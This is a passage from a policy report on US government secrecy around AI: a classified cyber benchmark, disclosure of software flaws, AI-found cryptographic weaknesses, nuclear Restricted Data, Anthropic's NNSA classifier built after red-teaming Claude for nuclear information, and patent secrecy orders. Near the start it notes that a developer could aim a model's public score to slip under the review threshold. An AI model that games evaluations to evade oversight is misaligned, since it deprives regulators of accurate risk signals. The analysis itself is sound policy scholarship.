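Each new model can narrow the range. If a fifth model scores 58 and is covered, the threshold lies above 55 and no higher than 58. If it is not covered, the threshold lies above 58 and no higher than 61. Outsiders still do not learn T, because the secret test may use a different scale, and they learn nothing about the test's problems. But a foreign developer could estimate whether its model would reach the threshold, and an American developer wanting to avoid the review could aim for a public score of about 55.

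The method fails if the public and secret tests rank models differently. Suppose a model with a public score of 50 is covered because it is very good at one kind of attack that the secret test emphasises. Since model B scored 55 and was not covered, no single public score can separate the two groups. Small differences in score may also be due to chance, since the same model can score 55 one day and 58 the next.

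Because the framework is voluntary, outsiders may also mistake a model that the NSA never assessed for one that fell below the threshold. If model B's developer had not submitted it, the estimated range for the threshold would be much wider, above 42 and no higher than 61.

The NSA could limit the leak by changing the test often and keeping each finding secret. But it cannot easily hide the effects of a finding. If a company gives a new model to selected partners first and says the government asked it to, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, people will reasonably suspect that the model has passed some threshold.

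### Proposed remedies

The Federation of American Scientists recommends that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research centres as independent assessors to check the test. These centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government and already have secure facilities and technical staff. They do not depend on money from the AI developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do in the government's programme for approving cloud services.

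Another layer of review would take time and money. The federation considers the cost manageable because the centres already have contracts with the department. Time could be the bigger difficulty, since the government has access to a model for at most 30 days. The centres would also be less independent of the government than of the developers. The NSA belongs to the department that pays them, and an assessor may hesitate to tell a major customer that its test is wrong. Letting the assessors report to Congress as well could help.

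The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency. The criteria would be based on an organisation's function, so a regional electricity company could see whether it qualified and what it would have to do. Publishing them would also make favouritism easier to spot. The main danger is that foreign hackers could use the criteria to guess which organisations have early access to the most powerful models, and some of those organisations will be easier to break into than the developers. Fixed criteria might also exclude a small but important software supplier that nobody thought of when writing them. NIST could reduce both problems by keeping partners' names confidential and allowing exceptions with written reasons.

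The government could also offer a public screening test. Developers would run it themselves, and only models above a published score would go on to the secret test. A small company with a weak model would know early that it faced no delay, and the NSA could concentrate on fewer models. DualChem shows that CAISI and a private company can develop such a test together. Its questions are private, however, so someone other than the model's developer would have to run it.

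A public screening test has the weaknesses that led the government to choose a secret one. Developers could train on the questions or deliberately keep their models' scores low, and the best models might soon answer nearly every question correctly. The published cut-off would also reveal roughly where the secret threshold lies. A cut-off well below that threshold would reveal less and miss fewer dangerous models, but more harmless models would have to take the secret test. The government would also need to test some models that scored below the cut-off, to catch any whose scores understated their abilities.

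Publishing the framework itself would be simpler, and the White House could do it without declassifying anything. It could remove passages about the threshold, security arrangements or a company's trade secrets. Companies may have accepted the terms expecting them to stay private, and some might be less willing to cooperate if competitors could read them. These concerns are a reason to withhold particular agreements, but they only weakly support withholding the rules that apply to everyone.

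Some critics want Congress to legislate. For the Center for American Progress, Conner proposes a law that would let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This would replace informal pressure with rules that a company could challenge. But it would also give the government an explicit power over releases, which section 3(c) avoids creating. A statute written around today's hacking tests could also be out of date before Congress passed it.

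## Flaws in software and encryption found by AI models

Keeping a flaw in widely used software secret endangers the public as well as the government's adversaries. If the NSA knows of a flaw in a common e-mail program, its analysts can use it to read a foreign ministry's messages, but the hospitals and banks that run the same program stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. Keeping a spy's name secret does not expose the public in this way. Publishing the flaw before there is a patch, the code that repairs it, is also dangerous because it shows attackers what to exploit. Researchers therefore usually tell the software's maker privately and publish the details once it has issued a patch.

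### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files across a network. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and former employees told the newspaper that it had produced an extraordinary amount of foreign intelligence. After the tool was stolen, the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April.

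In May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June, other attackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which a former White House adviser estimated caused more than $10 billion in damage.

The thieves stole a finished tool from the NSA, so nobody had to rediscover the flaw it exploited. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, customers would have had far longer to protect themselves. But many organisations had not installed the patch that Microsoft released two months before WannaCry, so earlier disclosure would not have protected everyone.

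### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the procedure by which US agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for their own use. "Equities" here means the agencies' competing interests. The process dates from 2010, but the White House did not publish a full charter until November 2017, six months after WannaCry. The charter favours disclosure unless an agency can show an overriding need to use the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. It works as follows:

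1. An agency learns of a flaw that is both newly discovered and not publicly known. It submits the flaw to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. Those with a stake in the decision have five business days to agree or object.
3. If an agency objects, the agencies concerned have seven business days to seek an agreement. If they fail, the case goes to the Equities Review Board.
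4. The board decides by consensus, or by majority vote if its members cannot agree.
5. An agency that disputes the result can appeal through the National Security Council's ordinary procedure for settling disagreements.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw normally tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep it, the board looks at the case again each year.

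The board meets monthly. Its members come from the Central Intelligence Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office, and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, the Treasury, Energy and Commerce. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department. The Commerce Department has a vote on the board, although it has only an advisory role in the classified AI benchmark. The software's maker has no seat and no right of appeal, and normally does not know that the board is discussing its product.

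On the defensive side, the members consider how many people use the product, how badly an attack could hurt them, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. On the offensive side, they consider how valuable the flaw is against important targets and whether the agency has another way to reach them. They also weigh the government's relations with industry and with other countries. The charter doesn't assign weights to these factors, so two boards could reasonably reach different decisions on the same flaw.

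The board can also choose something between full disclosure and silence. It may publish advice on protecting systems without describing the flaw, share the details with allies at a classified level, or limit how agencies use the flaw.

The exceptions are broad. Agreements with private companies or foreign governments can prevent disclosure, and some sensitive operations are exempt. A classified annex defines these categories. The agency reports exempt flaws to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many there are. A related gap appeared in 2016, when the FBI paid for a way into the iPhone of a gunman in the San Bernardino attack. The bureau said it had not bought the technical details of the method and therefore had nothing to submit.

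Government contracts with AI developers could widen the exception for private agreements. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's access to covered frontier models comes with nondisclosure requirements. If a developer's terms also covered flaws found by its model, an agency could argue that it was not free to disclose them. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether any agreement has such a clause.

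Few figures on the process are public. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The figure did not show how long the agency had used those flaws before disclosing them, or how serious the ones it withheld were. A law passed in December 2019 requires an annual count of disclosed flaws. The first count to become public, for 2023, was 39. Agencies had submitted 29 of these that year and the other ten in earlier years, so the yearly reviews sometimes reverse a decision to withhold a flaw. The count omits the flaws that the government withheld, so the public cannot calculate the share it discloses.

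### Flaws that never enter the process

Most flaws never reach the board, because private researchers and companies find them and report them to the software's maker. If an AI developer's model finds a bug in a web browser and the developer tells the browser's maker, the government has no decision to make. The charter also exempts flaws that come from security researchers or from the response to an attack, if they are meant to be disclosed quickly. Badly configured equipment is also outside the process, even if an attacker could easily get into it.

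The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw, which arguably includes hearing from a company about a flaw in someone else's product. But a decision to keep the flaw secret would bind only the agencies, so the company could still tell the product's maker unless it had agreed not to.

Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption may be outside the process too. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the process is tilted towards secrecy and probably does not apply to such weaknesses. The charter does cover flaws in cryptographic functions that the NSA has certified or approved. Anyone in government who finds one must report it to the NSA, which must then submit it to the process. But a new theorem about the mathematical problem on which a function depends may not count as a flaw in the function, and many of the algorithms that the public uses have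 no NSA approval.

### The clearinghouse for flaws found with AI

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which the White House published in full, gave the Treasury until 2 July 2026 to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency. The clearinghouse is to "deconflict" scanning, so that two teams do not unknowingly search the same product. It is also to find and confirm flaws, decide which repairs are most urgent, and help distribute patches.

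Participation is voluntary, whereas China requires companies to report flaws to the government. The order sets no deadline for telling a software maker about a flaw and does not specify who may see the flaw before it is fixed. Little is public about the clearinghouse's work since July, including how many flaws it has handled.

A bank might use an AI model to find a flaw in its database software and report it to the clearinghouse. The software's maker needs the details to write a patch. The NSA, which helps shape the clearinghouse, might learn of the flaw at the same time and be able to use it against foreign targets until the patch comes out. Section 2(d) neither permits nor forbids this, and does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A company worried about this can report directly to the maker, but then the clearinghouse cannot prevent duplicated work.

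As with jailbreaks, classifying the details would slow the repair, because the engineers who write patches mostly have no security clearance.

Flaws may be harder to fix than to find. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security products or the AI models, so they have an interest in the warning, but hospitals and water plants do often run old equipment that is hard to update. The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for defence, but it provides no new money for the staff who would have to use them.

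### The tests of Mythos on government systems

The public knows about the Mythos tests mainly from two people who described them differently. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said on 11 June 2026 that the model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Twelve days later, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified weaknesses within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time.

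A model might find a flaw in how a server handles very long messages. To exploit the flaw, the model has to write a message that makes the server run the attacker's commands, and then often has to get past other defences to reach anything secret. The flaw may turn out to be useless at any of these stages. ExploitBench, one of the tests that CAISI gave Kimi K3, measures only exploitation.

The official's correction describes what happened in those hours and does not show that Mythos could not have gone further. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws without human help at launch. The correction still matters for judging Warner's claim, because he was repeating someone else's account and may have used "broke into" loosely to mean finding ways in. The official was presumably closer to the tests, but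 was anonymous and had a reason to make the government's defences look better. Both accounts support the conclusion that the model found real weaknesses very quickly.

It is also unclear whether the model started outside the network or inside it. Breaking into an isolated network from the internet would be far more alarming than starting inside with an ordinary user's account provided by testers. Red teams often start inside to find out how much damage an intruder or a disloyal employee could cause.

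The test results probably can't all be handled the same way. The government can classify the list of weak points in its own networks. If one of them is a new flaw in a commercial firewall, however, thousands of companies may rely on the same firewall. Because the government ran the test that found the flaw, the flaw should go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process even though a private company built the model. The firewall's maker could then fix the flaw without learning which classified network used the firewall. If the weak point was only a badly chosen setting, the process would not apply and the agency would change the setting. Nobody has said publicly whether the tests led to any submissions to the process.

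### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that nobody is known to be able to solve quickly. RSA, one of the oldest methods still in use, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and needs much shorter keys. A company can patch a bug in its own program, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every program that uses the method, and fixing it may require replacing the method everywhere. Governments were already planning such a replacement because a large quantum computer could break both methods. The new algorithms, called post-quantum cryptography, rely on different problems.

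On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the change to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the notice, in which the NSA wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA described these discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a significant threat. On the same day the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency and the National Cyber Director's office issued a calmer joint statement that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to those cryptographic systems.

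The two assessments are compatible. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so an attack that becomes practical only in several years could expose a message sent today. But the assessments differed in tone, and without technical details to explain the difference, readers had to choose which to believe.

Anthropic and OpenAI issued a statement on 5 December confirming their part (Anthropic, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statement as coordinated with the administration. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical, have always existed, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

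The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, the exact dates of discovery, or how much easier the weaknesses make an attack. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were strengthening safeguards to stop models from helping to develop attacks on common cryptography. They will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

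The US government learned of the discovery first, and the companies consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of it from the Americans. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give details. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Google, endorsed the NSA's advice, though they may not all have known the reason for it.

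The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, gave the fullest outside confirmation on 3 December. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. When asked who had made the discovery, he referred the question to the NSA. The NCSC used the American notice to stress its existing timetable, which requires the most important British systems to change by the end of 2030.

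### Three ways of releasing cryptographic research

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had released two other sets of cryptographic results, which many people confused with the December findings.

| Research | State of the affected cryptography | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on HAWK and a weakened form of AES, July | No effect on systems in use | Anthropic described both attacks |
| Attack on lattice problems, 30 November | New standards that organisations are adopting, but the attack needs a quantum computer that does not exist | Anthropic published papers after consulting outside cryptographers and the government |
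| Undisclosed weaknesses, 5 December | In use now | That the weaknesses exist, and general advice |

HAWK is a proposed method for digital signatures, and AES is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Lattice problems are the mathematical basis of the main post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic said its lattice work lowered long-term confidence in some of them but had no practical effect on current security. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported research and still trusted its post-quantum standards. Soghoian points out that this statement seems to refer to the published lattice papers and does not address the undisclosed findings.

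The companies sensibly release less as the danger to existing systems grows. Cryptographers normally come to trust an algorithm after many people have publicly tried and failed to break it. Withholding an attack on an algorithm in use gives organisations time to replace the algorithm, but it also prevents other experts from checking the claim or finding a cheaper defence.

### Whether the December findings are classified

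The best evidence that some of the information is classified is Whitehouse's statement that the NCSC had learned of the discovery through classified channels. But officials also send unclassified material over classified networks, so not everything in the message was necessarily classified. Whitehouse also said that exploiting the weakness would remain "the domain of national security", which was a judgement about who could carry out such an attack.

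Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are "sworn to secrecy". The penalty he mentions for speaking out is losing access to further information. That penalty would fit either a confidentiality agreement or classification, though someone with a clearance could also be prosecuted for disclosing classified information.

In their statement, the companies present the restrictions as their own and do not mention a classification decision. No agency is known to have announced one. Anthropic and OpenAI made the discoveries using their own models, so an official probably could not classify the original findings unless the companies had worked under a government contract, given the government ownership of them, or asked for classification. No one has reported that they did any of these.

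The government can classify its own analysis as cryptology, for instance if NSA mathematicians improved the attack or estimated which foreign systems it could break. Most likely, therefore, the government's analysis is classified, and Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their research by agreement with officials.

### What outsiders worked out

Experts speculated despite the silence. In guidance published with its notice, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods. According to Matishak and Martin, the guidance does not describe those methods as broken, and none is currently approved for national security systems. The NSA also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary measure for systems that cannot change yet.

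Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the methods on the list with those the NSA still tolerated. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that RSA and a larger curve might be safe for a while. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would not be urgent without progress in building quantum computers. His reasoning is plausible, but the list may partly reflect older rules on which methods agencies may use.

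The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. He added that cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense. An attack on P-256 should take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. If a new method needed only 2<sup>110</sup>, cryptographers could call the curve broken, since the attack would be about 260,000 times faster. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 41 million years for that attack, but only about 20 minutes for one that took 2<sup>70</sup> steps. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government have revealed which end of this range is closer to the truth.

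Partial disclosure therefore gave foreign experts a strong hint about where to look, while ordinary organisations still did not know which systems to replace first. Soghoian worries that they will rush, which can take important systems offline. He compares the situation to the Year 2000 computer repairs without the years of planning. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and was using them, which only people with access to classified files can answer. If it did, an earlier warning could have made the change cheaper and safer.

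### How long a flaw stays secret

Keeping a flaw secret is much safer if nobody else is likely to find it. If other people find a share *r* of an agency's secret flaws in one year, a share of 1 − *r* is still unknown to others. If the rate stays the same, the share still unknown after *t* years is (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

| Found by others each year | Still unknown after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
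|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 89% | 75% |
| 15% | 85% | 72% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% |

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND give the lowest rate in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They studied more than 200 secret flaws and the tools that exploited them, and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, phones and other software, and estimated that more than one person found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

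The two studies measured different things. RAND's flaws came from a private collection, and its researchers could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so they missed any that rival spies kept secret. Herr and his colleagues used reports on popular products that many people were searching at once, which probably raised their rate. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, an agency could expect half of its flaws to go undiscovered by others for nearly 12 years, so keeping them secret looked fairly safe, apart from the risk of theft. Both studies predate the AI models that now search for flaws, so neither rate is a sound guide for a decision made in 2026.

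AI search should raise *r* because it makes searching cheaper and lets far more people do it. People who run the same model on the same code are also likely to find some of the same flaws, so their discoveries are less independent than those of human experts who search in different ways. The 50% rate in the table is an assumption because there is no reliable estimate for current models.

The December findings suggest that a weakness found by one laboratory may soon be found by another. The weaknesses had always existed, and two companies reported finding them separately within a few months. But the companies did not say whether they had found the same weakness, and two laboratories with similar models are a very small sample. The companies used the case to argue against restricting their research, since "American labs are not the only research labs". This argument is reasonable, but it is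 also a reason to protect everyone quickly, because if other laboratories can find the weaknesses, they will not stay secret.

Several things could hold the rate down. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, and developers train public models to refuse some requests for attacks. In July, Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, was well behind the American models at building attacks. Once many people have searched a program with one generation of models, the remaining flaws are the ones those models tend to miss. The rate would then fall until a better model arrived, so a constant *r* is only a rough approximation. Defenders' searches also count towards *r*, but defenders can repair the flaws they find, which ends both the danger and the agency's use of those flaws.

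A higher rediscovery rate would make the board's yearly review far too slow. If others found 50% of flaws in a year, they would find about 5.6% in a month, roughly what RAND estimated for a whole year. To run the same risk between reviews as in 2017, the board would have to reconsider every flaw monthly.

For encryption, the delay between warning and repair is much longer. The deadline for repairing Britain's most important systems is the end of 2030, about four years after the announcement. If the chance of someone else finding a given weakness were 5.7% a year, there would be a 79% chance that nobody else had found it by then, compared with 6% if the yearly chance were 50%.

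## Statutes that restrict information created outside government

Officials normally cannot classify a private company's own discovery under an executive order, but Congress can restrict such information by statute. Three statutes do so even when the government does not own or control the information. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear information secret regardless of who creates it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, defence agencies can block a patent and forbid the inventor to discuss the invention. Export-control law leaves information unclassified but restricts which foreigners may receive it.

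### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of these subjects:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
2. the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
3. the use of that material to produce energy

The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category, regardless of who created the data or paid for the work. On a literal reading, a physicist working at home who figured out an undisclosed feature of a bomb would immediately create Restricted Data. This is why such information is often called "born secret".

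Section 6.2(a) of Executive Order 13526, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, leaves Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Act. An official therefore does not have to show that the government controls such data, and the order's time limits on classification do not apply to it.

The Energy Department may declassify Restricted Data if publishing it would not pose an undue risk to the nation's defence and security. Under the department's *10 C.F.R. Subpart B*, an official applies published criteria, and anyone may propose information for release. Authorised holders who submit new information must protect it at least as Confidential while the department decides whether it is Restricted Data. The department released most of the basic science of power reactors long ago, which is why universities can teach it.

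The Energy and Defense Departments can also jointly move data that mainly concern the military use of weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still classified.

### The SILEX decision

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share modestly for most power stations and much more for bombs. In 1992 an Australian company, Silex Systems, began developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers, called Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation (SILEX). The American company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop the process in 1996.

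In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified "certain elements" of SILEX as Restricted Data (Department of Energy, *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process*, 2001). The notice did not identify those elements, so another inventor could not learn from it which ideas were secret. According to Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter on government secrecy, officials were concerned that the process could produce material for weapons as well as for power plants. A department official described the decision as "non-adversarial" and said the owners of SILEX would not contest it.

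The department published the notice because of a rule it adopted in 1998, after public interest groups criticised the idea of privately generated Restricted Data. Under that rule, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify such information, and they must do so in writing and announce each classification in the Federal Register.

This rule is hard to reconcile with the idea that nuclear information is born secret, because information that is secret from the start should not need to be classified. A private inventor could argue that no restriction applies until the Secretary classifies the information. The government could answer that a department's rule cannot narrow an act of Congress. SILEX did not settle the question because its owners cooperated.

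The department's director of classification recalled at least one case besides SILEX, involving a similar laser technology, which led Secrecy News to withdraw its claim that SILEX was the only one. A former director remembered that the government had also treated some of the private company KMS Fusion's work on laser fusion as classified in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, told "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it once a process had been demonstrated. These cases concerned new inventions, whereas the 1979 dispute over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb involved information the government had already classified.

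### When an AI model works out nuclear secrets

A commercial AI model might combine old physics papers, patents and declassified reports into a correct description of a weapon component that the government has never declassified. The Atomic Energy Act, unlike the executive order, could cover that description even if a private user obtained it, because the Act has no exception for deductions from public sources. Read literally, the Act would make the description Restricted Data both on the user's screen and on the developer's servers.

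The literal reading is very hard to apply. Neither the user nor the developer can reliably find out whether the answer is secret, and an official who confirmed the answer would reveal the secret. The model may also have mixed correct details with invented ones. The 1998 rule works for one laser process with known owners, but a chatbot could produce thousands of variations of an answer in a day. The Secretary could not personally rule on each one, and a public notice would show other users what to ask about.

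An unwitting user is probably at little risk of prosecution, because the Act's main penalties for disclosure require intent to injure the United States or reason to believe the data will be used to do so. A developer that ignored a government warning about its model would have a weaker defense. The Act covers only nuclear subjects, but *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats it as a precedent for classifying AI research. Stopping a model from disclosing such data is more practical for AI developers than classifying its answers afterwards.

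### Nuclear tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains U.S. nuclear weapons, began working with Anthropic in April 2024. Its staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information from Claude models in a secure environment. Anthropic and the agency then developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into concerning and harmless ones.

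The NNSA could not give Anthropic its classified knowledge, so it wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive. Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so it used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial test prompts. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

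In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300, so the harmless ones may have numbered only about 80. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations could plausibly make no mistakes on so small a sample. That error rate would matter in practice because almost all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless.

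The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's traffic. During heavy news coverage of the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about events there. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were entering dangerous prompts without knowing it was running. These results are encouraging, but they do not show how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed in real use.

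Anthropic's account does not include the list of warning signs or the findings of the NNSA's year of tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude ever produced something the agency considered Restricted Data. Anthropic said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

### How a patent application becomes secret

A patent normally gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how the invention works. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government suspend that exchange, even if it did not pay for the work and has no rights in it. Suppose an AI company applies to patent a training method that makes models much better at breaking into military networks. The application would go through these steps:

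1. The Patent and Trademark Office compares the application with a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is classified. According to Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, the 1971 list, which is public, included chemical warfare agents, solar generators and inflatable boats.
2. The office sends a sensitive application to a defence agency. For an invention in which the government has a property interest, the agency need only find that disclosure "might" harm national security, as the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* provides. For a purely private invention, it must find that disclosure would do so.
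3. If the agency makes that finding, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order.
4. Examiners keep working on the application until they find that the invention deserves a patent. They then stop, and the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent.
5. The order lasts for up to a year, and the office renews it each time the agency reports that the national interest still requires secrecy. In wartime an order lasts until a year after hostilities end, and in a declared national emergency until six months after the emergency ends.

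USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes three types of secrecy order, not all of which make the invention classified. One mainly prevents unlawful export and leaves the inventor fairly free to use the technology in the United States. Another requires people to handle the application like other classified material. The third is a general order for cases the others do not fit.

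The company can petition the office to lift or relax the order, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision. The company can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor considers success unlikely, because applicants may not know why the agency objected to the invention.

Anyone who knowingly violates a secrecy order can face a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. The patent office can also treat the invention as abandoned, and the inventor then loses any claim to compensation.

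### Compensation and the number of orders

An inventor may ask the agency to pay for losses that the order caused and for any use that the government made of the invention. If they cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Proving a loss is difficult because the order bars the inventor from showing the invention to the investors and customers whose interest would establish its value. In *Constant v. United States*, a court accepted in 1980 that lost financing and licensing deals could justify a claim, but after a trial the inventor received nothing because the evidence of damage was too speculative. A congressional committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation "appears more illusory than real".

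Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic applied for a patent in July 2007 and received a secrecy order at the Air Force's request in January 2009. They claimed compensation in 2012, but the Air Force refused to pay, so they sued in 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* records that the government settled for $63,000 in December 2015.

The number of orders in force rose from 5,915 at the end of fiscal year 2020 to 6,471 at the end of 2024, according to the office's figures, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office imposed 356 new orders in 2024, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the new orders, and the NSA requested two. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, gave a total of 6,543 for fiscal year 2025.

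Most patent secrecy orders cover work that the government did or paid for. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office calls orders on independent inventors "John Doe" orders. It issued between 0 and 29 of these a year from 2020 to 2024, and 18 in 2025.

### Why the Act misses most AI research

The Act applies only when someone files a patent application, and AI developers don't patent most of their methods. They keep them as trade secrets or publish them in papers. If a company discovers a dangerous training technique and doesn't file an application, the Patent Office has nothing to review. The Act also doesn't cover a test score or a list of ways around a model's safeguards, because nobody would try to patent either.

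The Act can also apply too late. American law lets inventors publish their work up to a year before they apply for a patent. An AI researcher might post a paper in January and apply in June, by which time anyone could have copied the method. A secrecy order could still cover unpublished details but could not recall the paper. Nestor argues that a patent reform, which took effect in 2013, made this problem worse by widening the exceptions for inventors who disclose their work before applying.

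### Gross's study of wartime secrecy orders

The best evidence on how secrecy orders affect research comes from the Second World War, when the patent office imposed about 11,200 of them, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications. The office lifted nearly all of the orders at once on 30 November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) uses this episode to study how secrecy affected firms and later inventions.

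Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications, about 75% of the likely total, in the records of three wartime agencies. He combined them with data on nearly 2.5 million patents granted from 1920 to 1979, including the earlier patents each one cited. He left out Manhattan Project patents because they differed from the rest and mostly stayed secret after 1945.

Firms that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some temporarily stopped patenting. The effect was strongest among firms outside the government's wartime research programme and weaker among large firms. At firms outside the programme, patents that had been secret for a long time were also cited less by later patents. Gross attributes this to follow-on inventions that were never made. In a case study of the chemical company Du Pont, he found evidence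 that products reached the market later because of the orders.

In a 2023 study of the peacetime Act, Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues measured this kind of loss. Inventions that stayed secret for five years received on average 45% fewer citations, and they did not catch up after the orders ended.

Secrecy also seems to have achieved its purpose. Gross found that new technical terms in the titles of secret patents seldom appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until after the war.

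These results are difficult to apply to AI. Citations are an imperfect measure of later invention, especially in a field where researchers learn more from papers and software than from patents. Agencies also chose sensitive inventions, which may have differed from others in ways that are hard to measure. But a similar shift away from affected fields is plausible in AI. If the government often made a certain kind of safety or security research secret, developers without government contracts might do less of it.

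### Export controls

Export controls restrict who may receive certain goods, software and technical information. The Commerce Department administers the rules for technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department those for defence articles. Controlled information need not be classified. An American engineer can discuss unclassified controlled information with an American colleague who has no security clearance, but may need a licence to share it with a foreign colleague, even within the United States. The Commerce Department calls this sharing a "deemed export", because the law treats it as an export to the colleague's country. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign for this purpose.

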